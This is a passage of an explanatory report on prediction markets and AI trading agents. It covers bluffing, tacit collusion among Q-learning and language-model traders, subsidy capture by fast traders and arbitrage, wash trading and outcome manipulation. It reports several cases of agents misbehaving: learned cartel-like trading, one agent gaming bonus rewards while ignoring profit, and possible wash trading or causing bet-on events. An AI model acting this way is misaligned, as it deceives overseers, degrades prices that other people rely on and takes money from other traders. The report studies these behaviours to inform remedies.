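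If Alice can trade both before and after Bob, she can also bluff. Chen and colleagues solve a version in which her first trade must either be honest or imitate a trader who has seen heads. In equilibrium, when Alice has tails, she pretends to have heads a third of the time. Bob can't tell whether she is bluffing, so if he has heads and sees her move the price to 0.50, he raises it only to 0.75.

When Alice has tails and bluffs, she loses $40.5 in the first round because she buys contracts she knows are worthless. Half the time, Bob also has tails and sells until the price falls to 0, so she can earn nothing more. The other half of the time, he raises the price to 0.75, and she makes $138.6 by selling until it falls to 0. On average she gains $28.8, the same amount she would have earned immediately by selling honestly.

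Alice benefits from bluffing because it makes Bob cautious when she really has heads. He then stops buying at 0.75 instead of 1, and she collects the remaining profit in the last round. Her average profit over both coins is $28.8, compared with $21.6 if she were always honest and Bob knew it. Honest play is not an equilibrium here, because if Bob trusted her, he would keep buying as the price approached 1 and she could earn far more by bluffing.

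The closing price is correct in every case, as it was in the earlier pump and dump with a false forecast. But the price after Bob's trade has an average Brier score of 0.06, compared with 0 if Alice had traded honestly. People who relied on the market before her last trade would have had a worse forecast, and the error would have remained if trading had stopped early.

These theorems describe ideal traders, and a trained agent would have to find the strategies by experience. Waiting should be much easier to learn than bluffing. The agent only has to do nothing at first, and in the coin example an attempt that waited for Bob would earn $13.1 more on average than one that traded at once. A bluff starts with a loss and becomes profitable only if the agent later reverses its position.

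Many real questions fit neither case exactly. Agents that have read the same news have overlapping information, and copies of one model that have read the same articles have nearly identical information. Traders who all have the same information race to use it, so these agents have little reason to wait. An agent that has only part of the information needed to answer a question does have a reason to wait. For example, if a merger needs approval from two regulators and the agent has worked out what one will decide, it could earn more by letting someone who understands the other regulator trade first.

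### Holding back in a Kyle market

An LMSR trader does best by moving the price all the way to their own estimate. But in Kyle's model, all the orders in a period execute at one price, so a trader who pushed that price to the true value would earn nothing. Informed traders therefore trade less than that, even when they will never trade again.

Take a version with two informed traders, which economists call a duopoly. Both know v, the amount by which an asset's value differs from its average. Each places an order in proportion to v, and the trader's intensity, β, is the size of the order per unit of v. Other people's random orders total u, and from the sum of all orders the market maker sets the difference between the price and the asset's average value as

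p = λ(β₁v + β₂v + u)

where λ is the price impact of one unit of orders. A trader earns v − p on each unit bought. If v and u each have a variance of 1, trader 1's expected profit is

β₁ × [ 1 − λ(β₁ + β₂) ]

Given trader 2's intensity β₂, trader 1 does best with β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). If both traders do this, each has an intensity of 1/(3λ). The market maker's best estimate of v uses λ = B/(B² + 1), where B is the sum of the two intensities. Solving these equations gives λ ≈ 0.47 and an intensity of 0.71 for each trader.

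If the two instead maximised their joint profit at the same λ, each would trade with an intensity of 0.53. Their joint profit would rise from 0.471 to 0.530, a factor of 9/8. The total of all orders would then reveal less about the asset, because random orders would make up more of it. The share of the asset's variance that total orders leave unexplained is

1 / (1 + B²)

and it rises from 0.33 to 0.47. If the asset's value typically differs from its average by 10 cents, the typical error in the price grows from 5.8 to 6.9 cents.

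The 9/8 ratio assumes that the market maker keeps using the old λ. Tran and Yu use this duopoly as a benchmark, and most of their language-model experiments make the same assumption. If the market maker noticed the change and adjusted λ, the cartel would gain only about 6%.

| Behaviour of the two traders | Intensity of each | Joint profit | Share of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
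| Cartel, λ unchanged | 0.53 | 0.530 | 0.47 |
| Cartel, market maker adjusts λ | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The last row also describes what a single informed trader would do. With n competing traders, the unexplained share of the variance is 1/(1 + n), so ten would leave only 9% unexplained, while a cartel of ten facing a market maker who adjusts would still leave 50%. Collusion therefore hides more information when more informed traders could have competed.

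Neither agent in this cartel lies or trades in the wrong direction. If a developer trained both agents on their combined profit, the reward would directly favour the cartel's trades, but agents rewarded for their own profit can each gain by cheating. While its rival trades at 0.53, an agent earns the most by trading at 0.80, which raises its own profit from 0.265 to 0.298 and lowers its rival's to 0.199.

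Cartels are usually said to survive because members punish anyone who cheats. If both traders would respond to any cheating by competing forever, each would then earn 0.236 per period. Tran and Yu calculate that this threat deters a trader who values the next period's profit at more than about 53% of the current one's. But the rival must first notice the cheating, which is hard because it increases the cheat's order by only 0.27 per unit of v, while the random orders have a standard deviation of 1. A trader who punished every suspicious price would often punish an innocent rival.

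### Punishment and bad luck among Q-learners

Learning agents can end up trading like a cartel without any agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two Q-learning agents in a repeated Kyle market. They added investors who buy when the price is below its usual level, regardless of the news, and a market maker who also tries to avoid holding a large position. Each agent observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. They ran the market 1,000 times for each setting, continuing each run until the agents' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

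With many of these investors and few random orders, the agents' profits rose about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, which made them about 10% higher than under competition. To find out how the agents sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order that moved the price against them. After a small movement, the agents changed nothing. After a larger one, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount regardless of the movement's size. They remained more aggressive than usual, but less so, for another period and then returned to normal. This closely resembles a known theoretical strategy in which traders punish each other whenever the price strays too far from the level a cartel would produce.

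When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the agents' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the agents' reactions to past prices supported the collusion.

In markets with many random orders, the agents did not react to such shocks at all, yet they still earned more than they would have in competition. Here the cause was a flaw in how they learned. Q-learners update their estimate of an order's value by this rule:

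new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + discounted value of the next situation)

where α sets how quickly it forgets old results. Suppose an agent has good news and buys heavily, but by chance the random traders also buy heavily. The price overshoots and the agent takes a large loss. Its estimate for that order falls so far that it stops choosing the order, and because it updates only the orders it tries, the estimate stays too low. After a lucky result, by contrast, the agent repeats the order until the estimate falls back to a realistic level. Large orders have more variable results, so the agent wrongly abandons more of them.

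Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. They call the collusion it produces "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". More noise from random orders makes a rival's behaviour harder to infer from the price, which weakens punishment, but it also produces more of the bad luck that causes over-pruning. The agents' extra profits were therefore high when there was very little noise or a great deal of it. The punishing agents took their extra profits mainly from the investors who ignored news, and the over-pruning agents took theirs mainly from the random traders.

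Dou and colleagues measure the harm to the market in three ways:

- Price informativeness is the variance of the informed traders' total order divided by the variance of the random orders. In the duopoly above, it falls from 2 under competition to 1.125 in the cartel with λ unchanged. The unexplained share equals 1/(1 + informativeness).
- Mispricing is the gap between the asset's value and the average price at that value. If the asset is worth 10 cents more than usual, the average price in the duopoly falls 3.3 cents short under competition and 5 cents short in the cartel.
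- Liquidity is high when a random order barely changes the position that the market maker has to take.

They report that collusion makes prices less informative, increases mispricing and reduces liquidity. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) note the paradox that agents need informative prices to infer each other's orders and punish cheating, but the resulting collusion makes prices less informative. In a market close to Kyle's original, where the market maker aims mainly for accurate prices, their theory rules out punishment based on prices, because informed traders already trade so cautiously that the price reveals too little about their orders. Only over-pruning can then sustain collusive profits.

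### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu test whether the agents would punish a cheat, which high profits alone can't show. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and all the random draws to come. In the copy, they replace one agent's action for a single period, for example with a larger order or a lower price. Both versions then continue. Apart from small computing discrepancies, any difference in the rival's behaviour between the two versions comes from the forced deviation.

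The researchers checked the test on agents they had told to punish deviations. When these agents could see each other's orders, they raised their trading intensity by 0.34 after a deviation. When they could see only the total of all orders, the response fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The test could therefore miss punishment in a noisy market.

Tran and Yu applied it to Q-learners in a Kyle market with two informed traders. The agents had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, which by the formula above leaves about 47% of the asset's variance unexplained. Yet when one agent deviated, its rival did not respond, and the deviating agent gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Agents that valued only the current period's profit, and so had no reason to fear punishment, traded even less. Over-pruning had caused the restraint, because the agents traded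 at about the competitive level when Tran and Yu updated the estimates for all possible orders after each period, instead of only the order the agent had chosen.

The two groups' results differ more for markets with little noise. Tran and Yu ran Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market and found that rivals did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. The deviating agent still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit. Dou and colleagues report that their agents were close to an equilibrium in which no small deviation would be profitable. Tran and Yu used a learning rate (α) of 0.15 and Dou and colleagues used 0.01, which may explain the difference.

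### What language models learned from profit

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on trading profit. In self-play, where both traders are copies of the model being trained, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to place an order equal to the value of v in its prompt, so its intensity was always 1.

In a market whose random orders had a standard deviation of 2, competition would have produced a trading intensity of 1.41, and a cartel would have produced 1.06. The model's trading looked like collusion and earned profits 15% above the competitive level, but its copy did not respond to a forced deviation. The model also traded the same way when it had no rival, and a version trained only on each period's immediate profit learned the same rule.

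A separate run in a market with half as much noise produced the same habit, where it was far too aggressive. The agents earned only 30% of the competitive profit. The effect on information reversed as well:

| Standard deviation of random orders | Agents' profit (competition = 1) | Share of variance unexplained by total orders | Share under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
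| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The unexplained shares follow from the reported intensities. In the quieter market, the habit cost the agents most of their profit and made their orders more revealing. Training did not correct it, because once the model places the same order in every attempt in a group, no attempt scores above the group's average and the model stops changing. Results also varied by model. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters ended near the competitive outcome in the noisier market, while one with 4 billion learned the same habit as the smallest model.

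Training against a rival that punished large orders produced a different kind of restraint. Tran and Yu wrote a trading program that placed the cartel's order but traded very aggressively for three periods whenever the model ordered too much. The model learned to stay within the limit. When they then paired it with a copy of itself, both traded almost exactly as a cartel would. They were still avoiding punishment, although neither would punish a deviation.

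They found more varied behaviour in a game where two firms set prices for similar products. A cartel in this game keeps prices high, and a firm cheats by undercutting. The prices don't aggregate information about an asset, so the game is useful here only for studying what agents learn from each other. The table compares models trained against three rivals and then paired with copies of themselves. Tit-for-tat is a program that copies the other firm's last price.

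| Rival during training | Profit (competition = 1) | Share of a 10% price cut that the copy followed | Gain from the cut (in periods of competitive profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercuts | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to charge a fixed markup over cost, whatever its rival did. Training against tit-for-tat taught it not to undercut, but it didn't learn to respond when a rival undercut. Another training rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. Against this rival, the model learned to match each cut, which raised its profit immediately because the rival soon raised its price again. When two models trained this way compete, they keep prices high and match each other's cuts, so a 10% cut loses money. Their profits are nearly the same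 as those of the models trained against tit-for-tat, which do nothing to enforce high prices.

The last row describes the first of nine training runs. In seven runs the two copies kept prices high, and in the other two they undercut each other down to cost or below. A 10% price cut lost money in four of the seven high-price runs, but only narrowly in two of those four. Even in the run shown, cuts of up to 5% were profitable. The models enforced a cartel only as a side effect of a rule they had learned for exploiting a cheat.

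A costly price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more, but none of the language models learned to start one by itself. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a rival's price cut. When Tran and Yu forced one response in ten to be a price war, the model learned to start them, but usually only in situations like those in which it had been forced to. Q-learners that tried every price learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. A language model already familiar with cartels might try punishment more often, but untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters did so in at most 1.5% of their responses.

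Larger commercial models behaved differently without any training on profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive intensity in the Kyle market. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10% price cut, although only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models wrote about them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, so a developer who searched agents' notes for such plans would find many that the agents never carried out.

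### What counts as collusion, and what to do about it

Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the agents earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Over-pruning meets this definition. Tran and Yu also require enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to a deviation strongly enough to make it unprofitable. By their definition, over-pruning, fixed habits and acting as if an absent punisher were present are not collusion. Competition law usually focuses on agreements between people, and these agents made none.

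Neither group requires collusion to be intentional. Tran and Yu count a rule of copying the rival's last price as enforcement even if the agent learned it for another purpose. Someone who thinks collusion must be deliberate would reject both this and the broader definition. Whether the behavior is called collusion matters little for information quality. The over-pruning Q-learners left about 47% of the asset's variance unexplained, the same as a cartel with λ unchanged, and the model with the fixed habit left 50% unexplained in the noisier market.

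The right remedy depends on the cause. If agents punish each other based on past prices, hiding those prices can end the collusion, as it did for Dou and colleagues. It would not help an agent that has wrongly abandoned large orders. That agent needs better estimates of the orders it didn't place, or a smaller α so that one unlucky trade counts for less. Adding random orders to the market would disrupt punishment but make agents more likely to abandon large orders wrongly.

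Training on profit could also keep agents from fixing their own learning. In one experiment, Dou and colleagues let the agents choose their own α. The agents could settle on a cruder way of learning even though any one of them would have earned more by switching alone to a better one. A developer who chose training settings by profit might therefore preserve the flaw.

An agent with a fixed habit needs more varied training. One that always orders exactly v would do badly if the amount of noise changed between episodes, so varying the noise in training could reveal the weakness before the habit took hold. An agent that keeps its orders small to avoid punishment, when no rival would punish it, needs to train against rivals that don't punish so that it can learn that larger orders earn more.

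The effect of a new competitor would also depend on whether agents punish aggressive trading. If they don't, an outside trader with the same information could trade aggressively and profit, and the price would become more informative. If they do, the newcomer would earn less and might leave. But agents in a Kyle market punish by trading more aggressively on their own information, so the price would still become more informative while the punishment lasted.

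## Collecting a market maker's subsidy without adding information

Unlike the colluding and bluffing agents, which withheld part of what they knew, an agent can also take a market maker's money when it knows nothing that others don't. The sponsor of an LMSR market pays for any trade that improves the price's score, including trades that someone else would have made a moment later and trades that copy a price from another market.

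### The race to trade on an announcement

Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 has a price of 0.50 when an official announces that the event has happened. The first trader to read the announcement buys 459.5 contracts for $391.2, which moves the price to 0.99. The contracts pay $459.5, so the trader gains $68.3 of the $69.3 the sponsor can lose at most. Everyone else would have known the answer moments later, so the sponsor has paid nearly its whole budget to get the correct price a few seconds sooner.

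Earlier forecasts leave much of this profit for the first trader to read the announcement. Suppose a forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 80% moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 a month before the announcement, for an expected profit of $19.3. The first trader to read the announcement then gains $21.3 by moving the price to 0.99 if the event happens, or $159.9 by moving it to 0.01 if it doesn't. That trader's expected gain is $49.0, about two and a half times the forecaster's.

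An agent that is sure of winning the race may have no reason to forecast. If it trades on its forecast and then on the announcement, it makes $47.0 + $21.3 when the event happens and −$91.6 + $159.9 when it doesn't. Both sums equal the $68.3 it would have earned by waiting. A profit reward would therefore not encourage this agent to research the question, and would discourage it if research cost anything. Trading early is more profitable than waiting only if somebody else might trade on similar evidence in the meantime or trade on the announcement first.

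Order books have races too, but there the money comes from other traders. News puts every standing offer out of date at once, and the first trader to reach the exchange can accept those offers before their owners cancel them. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes research on the London Stock Exchange that found such races were frequent, lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of trading. The owners of the offers recover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary traders pay for the races.

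People also trade on outcomes after the event. Wired reported that people traded more than $600 million in Polymarket's election contracts after the races had ended, according to Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). Presumably, some holders of winning contracts wanted their money early and sold for slightly less than the full payout to buyers who were willing to wait. Once everyone knows the winner, such trades add nothing to the forecast.

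### An agent trained to trade against slow prices

One hobbyist project trained an agent to profit from a delay of this kind. Polymarket lists contracts on whether the price of a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over 15 minutes. The cryptocurrencies themselves, and futures on them, trade on much busier exchanges such as Binance. Nikshep Saravanan wanted the agent to watch those exchanges and trade on Polymarket before its prices caught up. The original code is in humanplane's 2025 GitHub repository, *Cross-Market State Fusion*.

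The agent is a small neural network that takes as input Binance's futures prices and orders, along with Polymarket's order book. At each step it can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or do nothing. Its reward is the money it gains or loses when it closes a position, which depends on how Polymarket's price has moved and not on whether the contract pays out. The agent therefore learns to predict where other traders will soon move the price.

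An early version also gave the agent tiny bonuses for habits such as trading with the recent trend. The agent learned to collect the bonuses and ignore its profits. About 90% of its training records looked like successes, but only about 20% of its trades made money. Saravanan removed the bonuses and rewarded only profit.

In simulated trading using live prices, the final version made about $50,000 in roughly ten hours, with no more than $2,000 at stake at any time. The agent sent no real orders, and the simulation filled every order instantly at the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Saravanan expects results to be 20% to 50% worse in live trading.

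That estimate looks optimistic. The agent made 29,176 trades of $500, for an average profit of $1.72 each. At 50 cents, $500 buys 1,000 contracts. If the best offers to buy and sell were one cent apart, accepting one would cost half a cent more per contract than the midpoint, or $5 per trade, about three times the average profit. Zang and colleagues report that Polymarket charges traders a 1.8% fee for accepting offers in its five-minute Bitcoin contracts. A fee of that size would take another $9. The results also cover only one session, which isn't enough to tell whether the agent would make money on other days.

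*CMF-2* compares a similar model, trained by a second hobbyist, shubhxho, with a simple rule for trading on the lag. In 80 simulated episodes that the model had not seen, the rule made an average of 1.76 and the model made 1.13. If the result also holds in live trading, the profit in these markets comes from seeing the fast price first, and a learned forecast adds little.

Such an agent would make Polymarket's price more current if it traded in the live market. But anyone who wanted to know where Bitcoin was heading could already look at Binance, so the agent would only move information from one public place to another.

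### One question in two markets

Copying a price is easier still when a sponsor lists the same question twice. Suppose two LMSR markets, each with b = 100, open at 0.50, and an informed trader moves the first to 0.80. A second trader can then move the other market to 0.80 without doing any research and expect to earn the same $19.3. The second market doubles the sponsor's largest possible loss to $138.6 but gives the sponsor no new information.

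The second trader can also make a risk-free profit through arbitrage, which means exploiting inconsistent prices without betting on the outcome. Buying 69.3 "yes" contracts in the market at 0.50 costs $40.5, and buying 69.3 "no" contracts in the market at 0.80 costs $18.2. One of the two sets must pay out $69.3, so the trader keeps $10.5.

Both markets now stand at 0.67. If the informed trader was right, the first market's price has become less accurate, because the arbitrageur didn't know which price to trust. The second market's price has improved by more, so the two markets' combined expected score has risen, by exactly the $10.5 that the sponsor paid. If the informed trader is still watching, they could earn more by restoring both prices to 0.80.

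Duplicates are fairly common across exchanges. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. About 6% appeared on several platforms at once, with prices that differed by 2% to 4% on average after trading costs. A trader who buys "yes" on one platform for 50 cents and "no" on another for 47 cents is sure to gain 3 cents, but the 97 cents stay tied up until both contracts settle. Gebele and Matthes attribute the lasting price differences to this delay.

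Some contracts that look identical are different bets. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's highest temperature using a weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. An agent that took opposite sides of the two contracts, expecting a riskless profit, would sometimes lose both bets. If its training data contained no days when this happened, training on profit would reinforce the trade anyway.

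### Related markets whose prices don't add up

Inconsistent prices also arise when an exchange runs a separate order book for each possible outcome of one event. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win, and the "yes" prices are 40, 35 and 28 cents, which add up to $1.03. A trader can buy "no" on the first candidate for 60 cents and "no" on the second for 65 cents. If either of them wins, the pair pays $1, and if the third wins, it pays $2, so the pair is worth $1 plus a "yes" contract on the third candidate. Polymarket lets traders convert the pair into these immediately, so the trader receives $1, sells the "yes" contract for 28 cents and makes a profit of 3 cents.

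Traders can't make the reverse exchange. If the three prices add up to only 97 cents, a trader can buy all three "yes" contracts, but usually has to hold them until settlement to collect the dollar. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) looked for both kinds of pricing error in sampled hours of April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which the prices added up to less than a dollar, which traders could not convert, and only 36 in which the prices added up to more than a dollar, which they could.

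Such trades made an estimated $1.12 million in total profit, less than 0.01% of the money that has passed through Polymarket. Nearly all of the profit came from conversions. The typical profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests that more traders were competing for the same errors.

Other estimates are far higher. Saguillo (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, put the profit from Polymarket arbitrage at $40 million. For the same twelve months, Gebele and colleagues found $291,424. They counted only trades with an identifiable way of collecting the profit, such as a conversion within seconds of the purchases. Saguillo allowed more time between trades and let a trader leave out unlikely outcomes, which makes the trade a bet. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) points out that a researcher who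 adds up the profit visible in successive snapshots of an order book counts the same offer repeatedly, although only one trader can accept it. A training simulation that refilled the offer after every trade would have the same flaw and would teach the agent to look for a profit that is available only once.

A single LMSR market that covers all the outcomes doesn't have this problem, because its prices always add up to 1. With separate order books, the total tends to move further from 1 as outcomes are added. Zang and colleagues measured the cost of buying "yes" on every outcome in 16,036 Polymarket events. By their estimate, this costs almost 10 cents more in an event with ten outcomes than in one with two, mostly because the buyer pays the gap between buying and selling prices in each book.

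### Why a round trip earns nothing

An agent cannot take an LMSR sponsor's money by pushing the price up and then selling into its own rise. The proof needs only the fact that a trader who changes the numbers of contracts sold from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). Suppose an agent buys a bundle of contracts d and then sells the same bundle back, with no other trades in between. It pays

[ C(q + d) − C(q) ] + [ C(q) − C(q + d) ] = 0

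The result is zero for any b, any starting price and any trade size. It is also zero for a longer sequence of trades that ends where it began, because each intermediate cost is added once and subtracted once. A fee would make it a loss. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned round trips that made money, but only because the price impact in their simulation grew less than proportionally with trade size.

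To profit, the agent needs somebody else to trade before it sells. Suppose it raises the price from 0.50 to 0.80 by buying 138.6 contracts for $91.6. Another trader then buys 81.1 contracts for $69.3, which moves the price to 0.90. The agent sells its contracts for $112.4, for a profit of $20.8. Without the agent, the other trader would have paid $48.6 for the same contracts, so the agent's profit came entirely from that trader. The sponsor's position and the final price, 0.69, are the same as if the agent had never traded.

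On blockchains, where automated market makers are common, people do this deliberately. *Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers* (Chan, Wu and Shi, 2024) describes how whoever arranges the transactions in a block can place a purchase just before a customer's order and a sale just after it. The customer then pays the highest price they had agreed to pay. An agent without that power would have to guess when an order was coming, or cause one by publishing a false forecast.

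The same cancellation makes it pointless to split a trade on an LMSR. Ten small purchases, even from ten different accounts, cost exactly as much as one large purchase. But some reward rules favour splitting. Suppose a sponsor paid every account for its improvement on the opening price instead of the latest one. Ten accounts that all reported 0.80 would expect to earn $193 between them, although the last nine added no information. A welcome bonus for each new account also rewards splitting.

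Fortnow and Sami designed a scoring rule for traders with limited budgets and proved that, under this rule, splitting a trade among several identities never raises the total profit. Chan and colleagues treat this property as a basic requirement for an anonymous market, because the rules can't depend on knowing how many people are behind the orders. The requirement matters more when AI agents are trading, because an agent could easily open and run many accounts.

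### Trading with oneself to collect rewards

Exchanges often pay traders for volume, or for keeping offers in the order book, hoping that a busy market will attract others. An agent can collect these payments through wash trading, buying and selling without really changing one's position, usually between accounts that one person controls.

On an LMSR without fees, an agent can easily collect a trading subsidy without adding information, because buying contracts and selling them back costs nothing. Suppose the sponsor adds a reward of 0.1 cents for each contract traded. An agent could buy 100 contracts, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.73, then sell them back and collect 20 cents. It could repeat this all day, and anyone who checked the price between the purchase and the sale would see 0.73, which reflects no new information.

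Fees limit the problem on an order book but don't remove it. When a Kalshi contract trades at 50 cents, the two sides together pay 2.19 cents per contract in fees. Wash trading for a flat reward per contract would be profitable only if the reward exceeded that. But suppose an exchange pays $1,000 to any account that trades 100,000 contracts in a month, and an agent has reached 60,000 through honest trades. Trading the other 40,000 with a second account would cost $876 in fees, so the agent would gain $124.

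CFTC staff warned exchanges about this in an advisory on 12 August 2026, summarised in Chmiel's *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (2026). According to InGame, staff identified steep tiers and threshold bonuses as a risk because they can lead people to trade only to reach a target. Staff also recommended that exchanges work out which behaviour each reward might encourage and then look for it, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. In September, Kalshi (2026) publicly denied rumours of wash trading in its perpetual futures, which are a separate product from its event contracts.

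The best evidence on how much people wash trade comes from Polymarket, whose trades are public. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) first scores each account by how often it closes its positions before settlement. Honest market makers also close positions early, so the method then repeatedly averages each account's starting score with the scores of the accounts it traded with. An account keeps a high score only if it closes its positions early and trades mainly with accounts that do the same.

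By this measure, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% by October. It was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check users' identities at the time, and many users expected it to give away a new digital token in proportion to past activity. Sirolly and colleagues think the expected giveaway was a motive for wash trading. They have no confirmed cases to check their method against, so the figures are estimates.

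Narrower definitions of wash trading give much lower figures. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only trades within one account and trades that the same two accounts reversed within minutes. Across 600 markets, the median share was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) looked for closed loops of up to five trades and found almost none in its comparison of market categories. Sirolly and colleagues show that such methods miss a lot, since many suspicious chains never form a closed loop, sometimes because an outsider accepts an order meant for an accomplice. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied their method to markets on whether events would happen by a deadline and flagged 13.8% of traded shares. It removed the flagged trades before measuring what prices revealed, because wash trades can move a price without carrying information.

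Outsiders who intercept these orders also make wash trading costly. Sirolly and colleagues found that the clusters of suspicious accounts typically lost money on their trades. Rewarding an agent for trading profit alone would therefore discourage wash trading, but rewarding it for growth in its account balance would also count the exchange's bonuses and could encourage wash trading. Developers might choose the balance because it is easier to read.

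Wash trading also misleads people who never trade with the agent. Polymarket ranks the markets on its home page by 24-hour volume, and readers tend to take a heavily traded price as the view of a large crowd. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information.

### When the sponsor's loss is a fair price

Few people defend wash trading, but arbitrage and fast trading are useful. An automated market maker's price changes only when somebody trades, so after news it stays wrong until then. The first trader to react corrects it, and the arbitrageur in the duplicate markets improved their combined score by exactly what the sponsor paid. A sponsor who wants current, consistent prices has to pay someone to keep them that way. Aldridge also cites evidence from stock markets that automated trading made prices more informative. When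 Taiwan's exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading in 2020, the prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient, although faster traders took more of the gains.

An LMSR pays the same for an improvement that lasts five seconds as for one that lasts five weeks, which weakens this defence. In the earlier example, the forecaster expected to earn $19.3 for improving the price for a month, while the fast reader expected to earn $49.0 for improving it for a few seconds. That might be fair if someone had to act within those seconds, such as a trader hedging a large position, but it is poor value for a sponsor who wanted a forecast to plan by.

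Prices in an order book can adjust to public news without anyone collecting a subsidy. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that market makers in an order book can cancel or revise their offers when they read the news, so the displayed price can change before anybody trades. They still lose money when a faster trader accepts an old offer before they can change it. But by competing to update quickly, they make some of the price corrections that an LMSR sponsor has to pay traders to make.

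Zang and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to the LMSR. They model an order book and an LMSR market that run side by side on the same event. News arrives that will move the correct price from 0.50 to, for example, either 0.20 or 0.80, and informed traders see it first. Market makers in the order book have to post their offers beforehand and can't cancel them. To avoid losing to the informed traders, they buy at no more than 0.20 and sell at no less than 0.80, so an observer learns almost nothing from their offers. The informed traders go to the LMSR instead and move its price to the correct level. With b = 100 and no fees, the LMSR sponsor loses $19.3 to them. Doubling b doubles the loss for the same news. The sponsor can recover some of it from fees and from uninformed traders who arrive later and overpay.

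This result depends on the rule that market makers can't cancel. All the informed traders in the model also see the same news, so if one didn't trade on it, another would. The subsidy therefore pays largely for speed. In a real order book, makers who saw the news could move their offers, which would also update the displayed price.

The case for a subsidy is stronger when one person knows something that nobody else is about to learn. In an order book, as Hanson warned, nobody may be willing to trade with that person, but an LMSR always offers a price. The same $19.3 then buys a forecast that would otherwise have stayed private. Aldridge similarly judges the subsidy worth its cost while traders are scarce, and less so once more arrive.

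Polymarket's history fits this pattern loosely. It used an automated market maker, with a different formula from the LMSR, until late 2022. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports that Polymarket then moved to order books, citing a smaller gap between buying and selling prices and no need to subsidise each market. Under the automated market maker, about 40% of the pricing errors that Gebele and colleagues found between related outcomes lasted more than 50 minutes, and some lasted over a day. Anyone could have made money by correcting them, but few people were trading. In the order books of 2026, the errors that Gebele and colleagues could observe from start to finish typically disappeared in about 16 seconds, though more than half of all the errors outlasted the observation period. Polymarket was also much larger by then, so the change of mechanism may explain only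 part of the difference.

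## Changing the event or the way it is settled

A trader who holds enough contracts can also profit by making them pay out, unlike the fast traders and arbitrageurs who collect a subsidy without affecting the events they bet on. The trader can cause the event, as when an employee bets that a project will be late and then works slowly. The trader can also move the number that settles the contract, such as a closing price or a thermometer reading, or influence whoever reports or rules on the result.

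### When changing the outcome pays

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1, and some action would raise their chance of winning by d. The action is profitable on average if

N × d > cost of the action

The trader in the earlier LMSR example, who holds 138.6 contracts, would gain $13.86 from an action that made the event ten percentage points more likely. Someone with 10,000 contracts would gain $10 from an increase of a tenth of a percentage point. Most people wouldn't bother to act for $10, but an AI agent can send an email for much less than that, so even such a small effect could be profitable.

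An LMSR limits how much anyone can earn this way. A trader who raises the price from p to r and then makes the event happen gains b ln(r/p). Since r can't exceed 1, the gain is always less than

b × ln(1/p)

With b = 100, the limit on profit is $69.3 for an event priced at 50%, $299.6 at 5% and $460.5 at 1%. Preventing the 5% event would earn at most $5.1. The formula pays most for the outcomes that traders thought least likely, which makes sense if the trader discovered something surprising but not if the trader caused the outcome.

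The limit applies to a plan made in advance, and a trader who has already bought the contracts may be willing to spend more. Suppose the trader holds the 459.5 contracts from the earlier announcement example, and the event now looks certain to fail. Forcing it to happen is worth $459.5, even though the whole plan could never have earned more than $68.3. An order book has no such formula, so the possible winnings depend on how many contracts other people are willing to sell.

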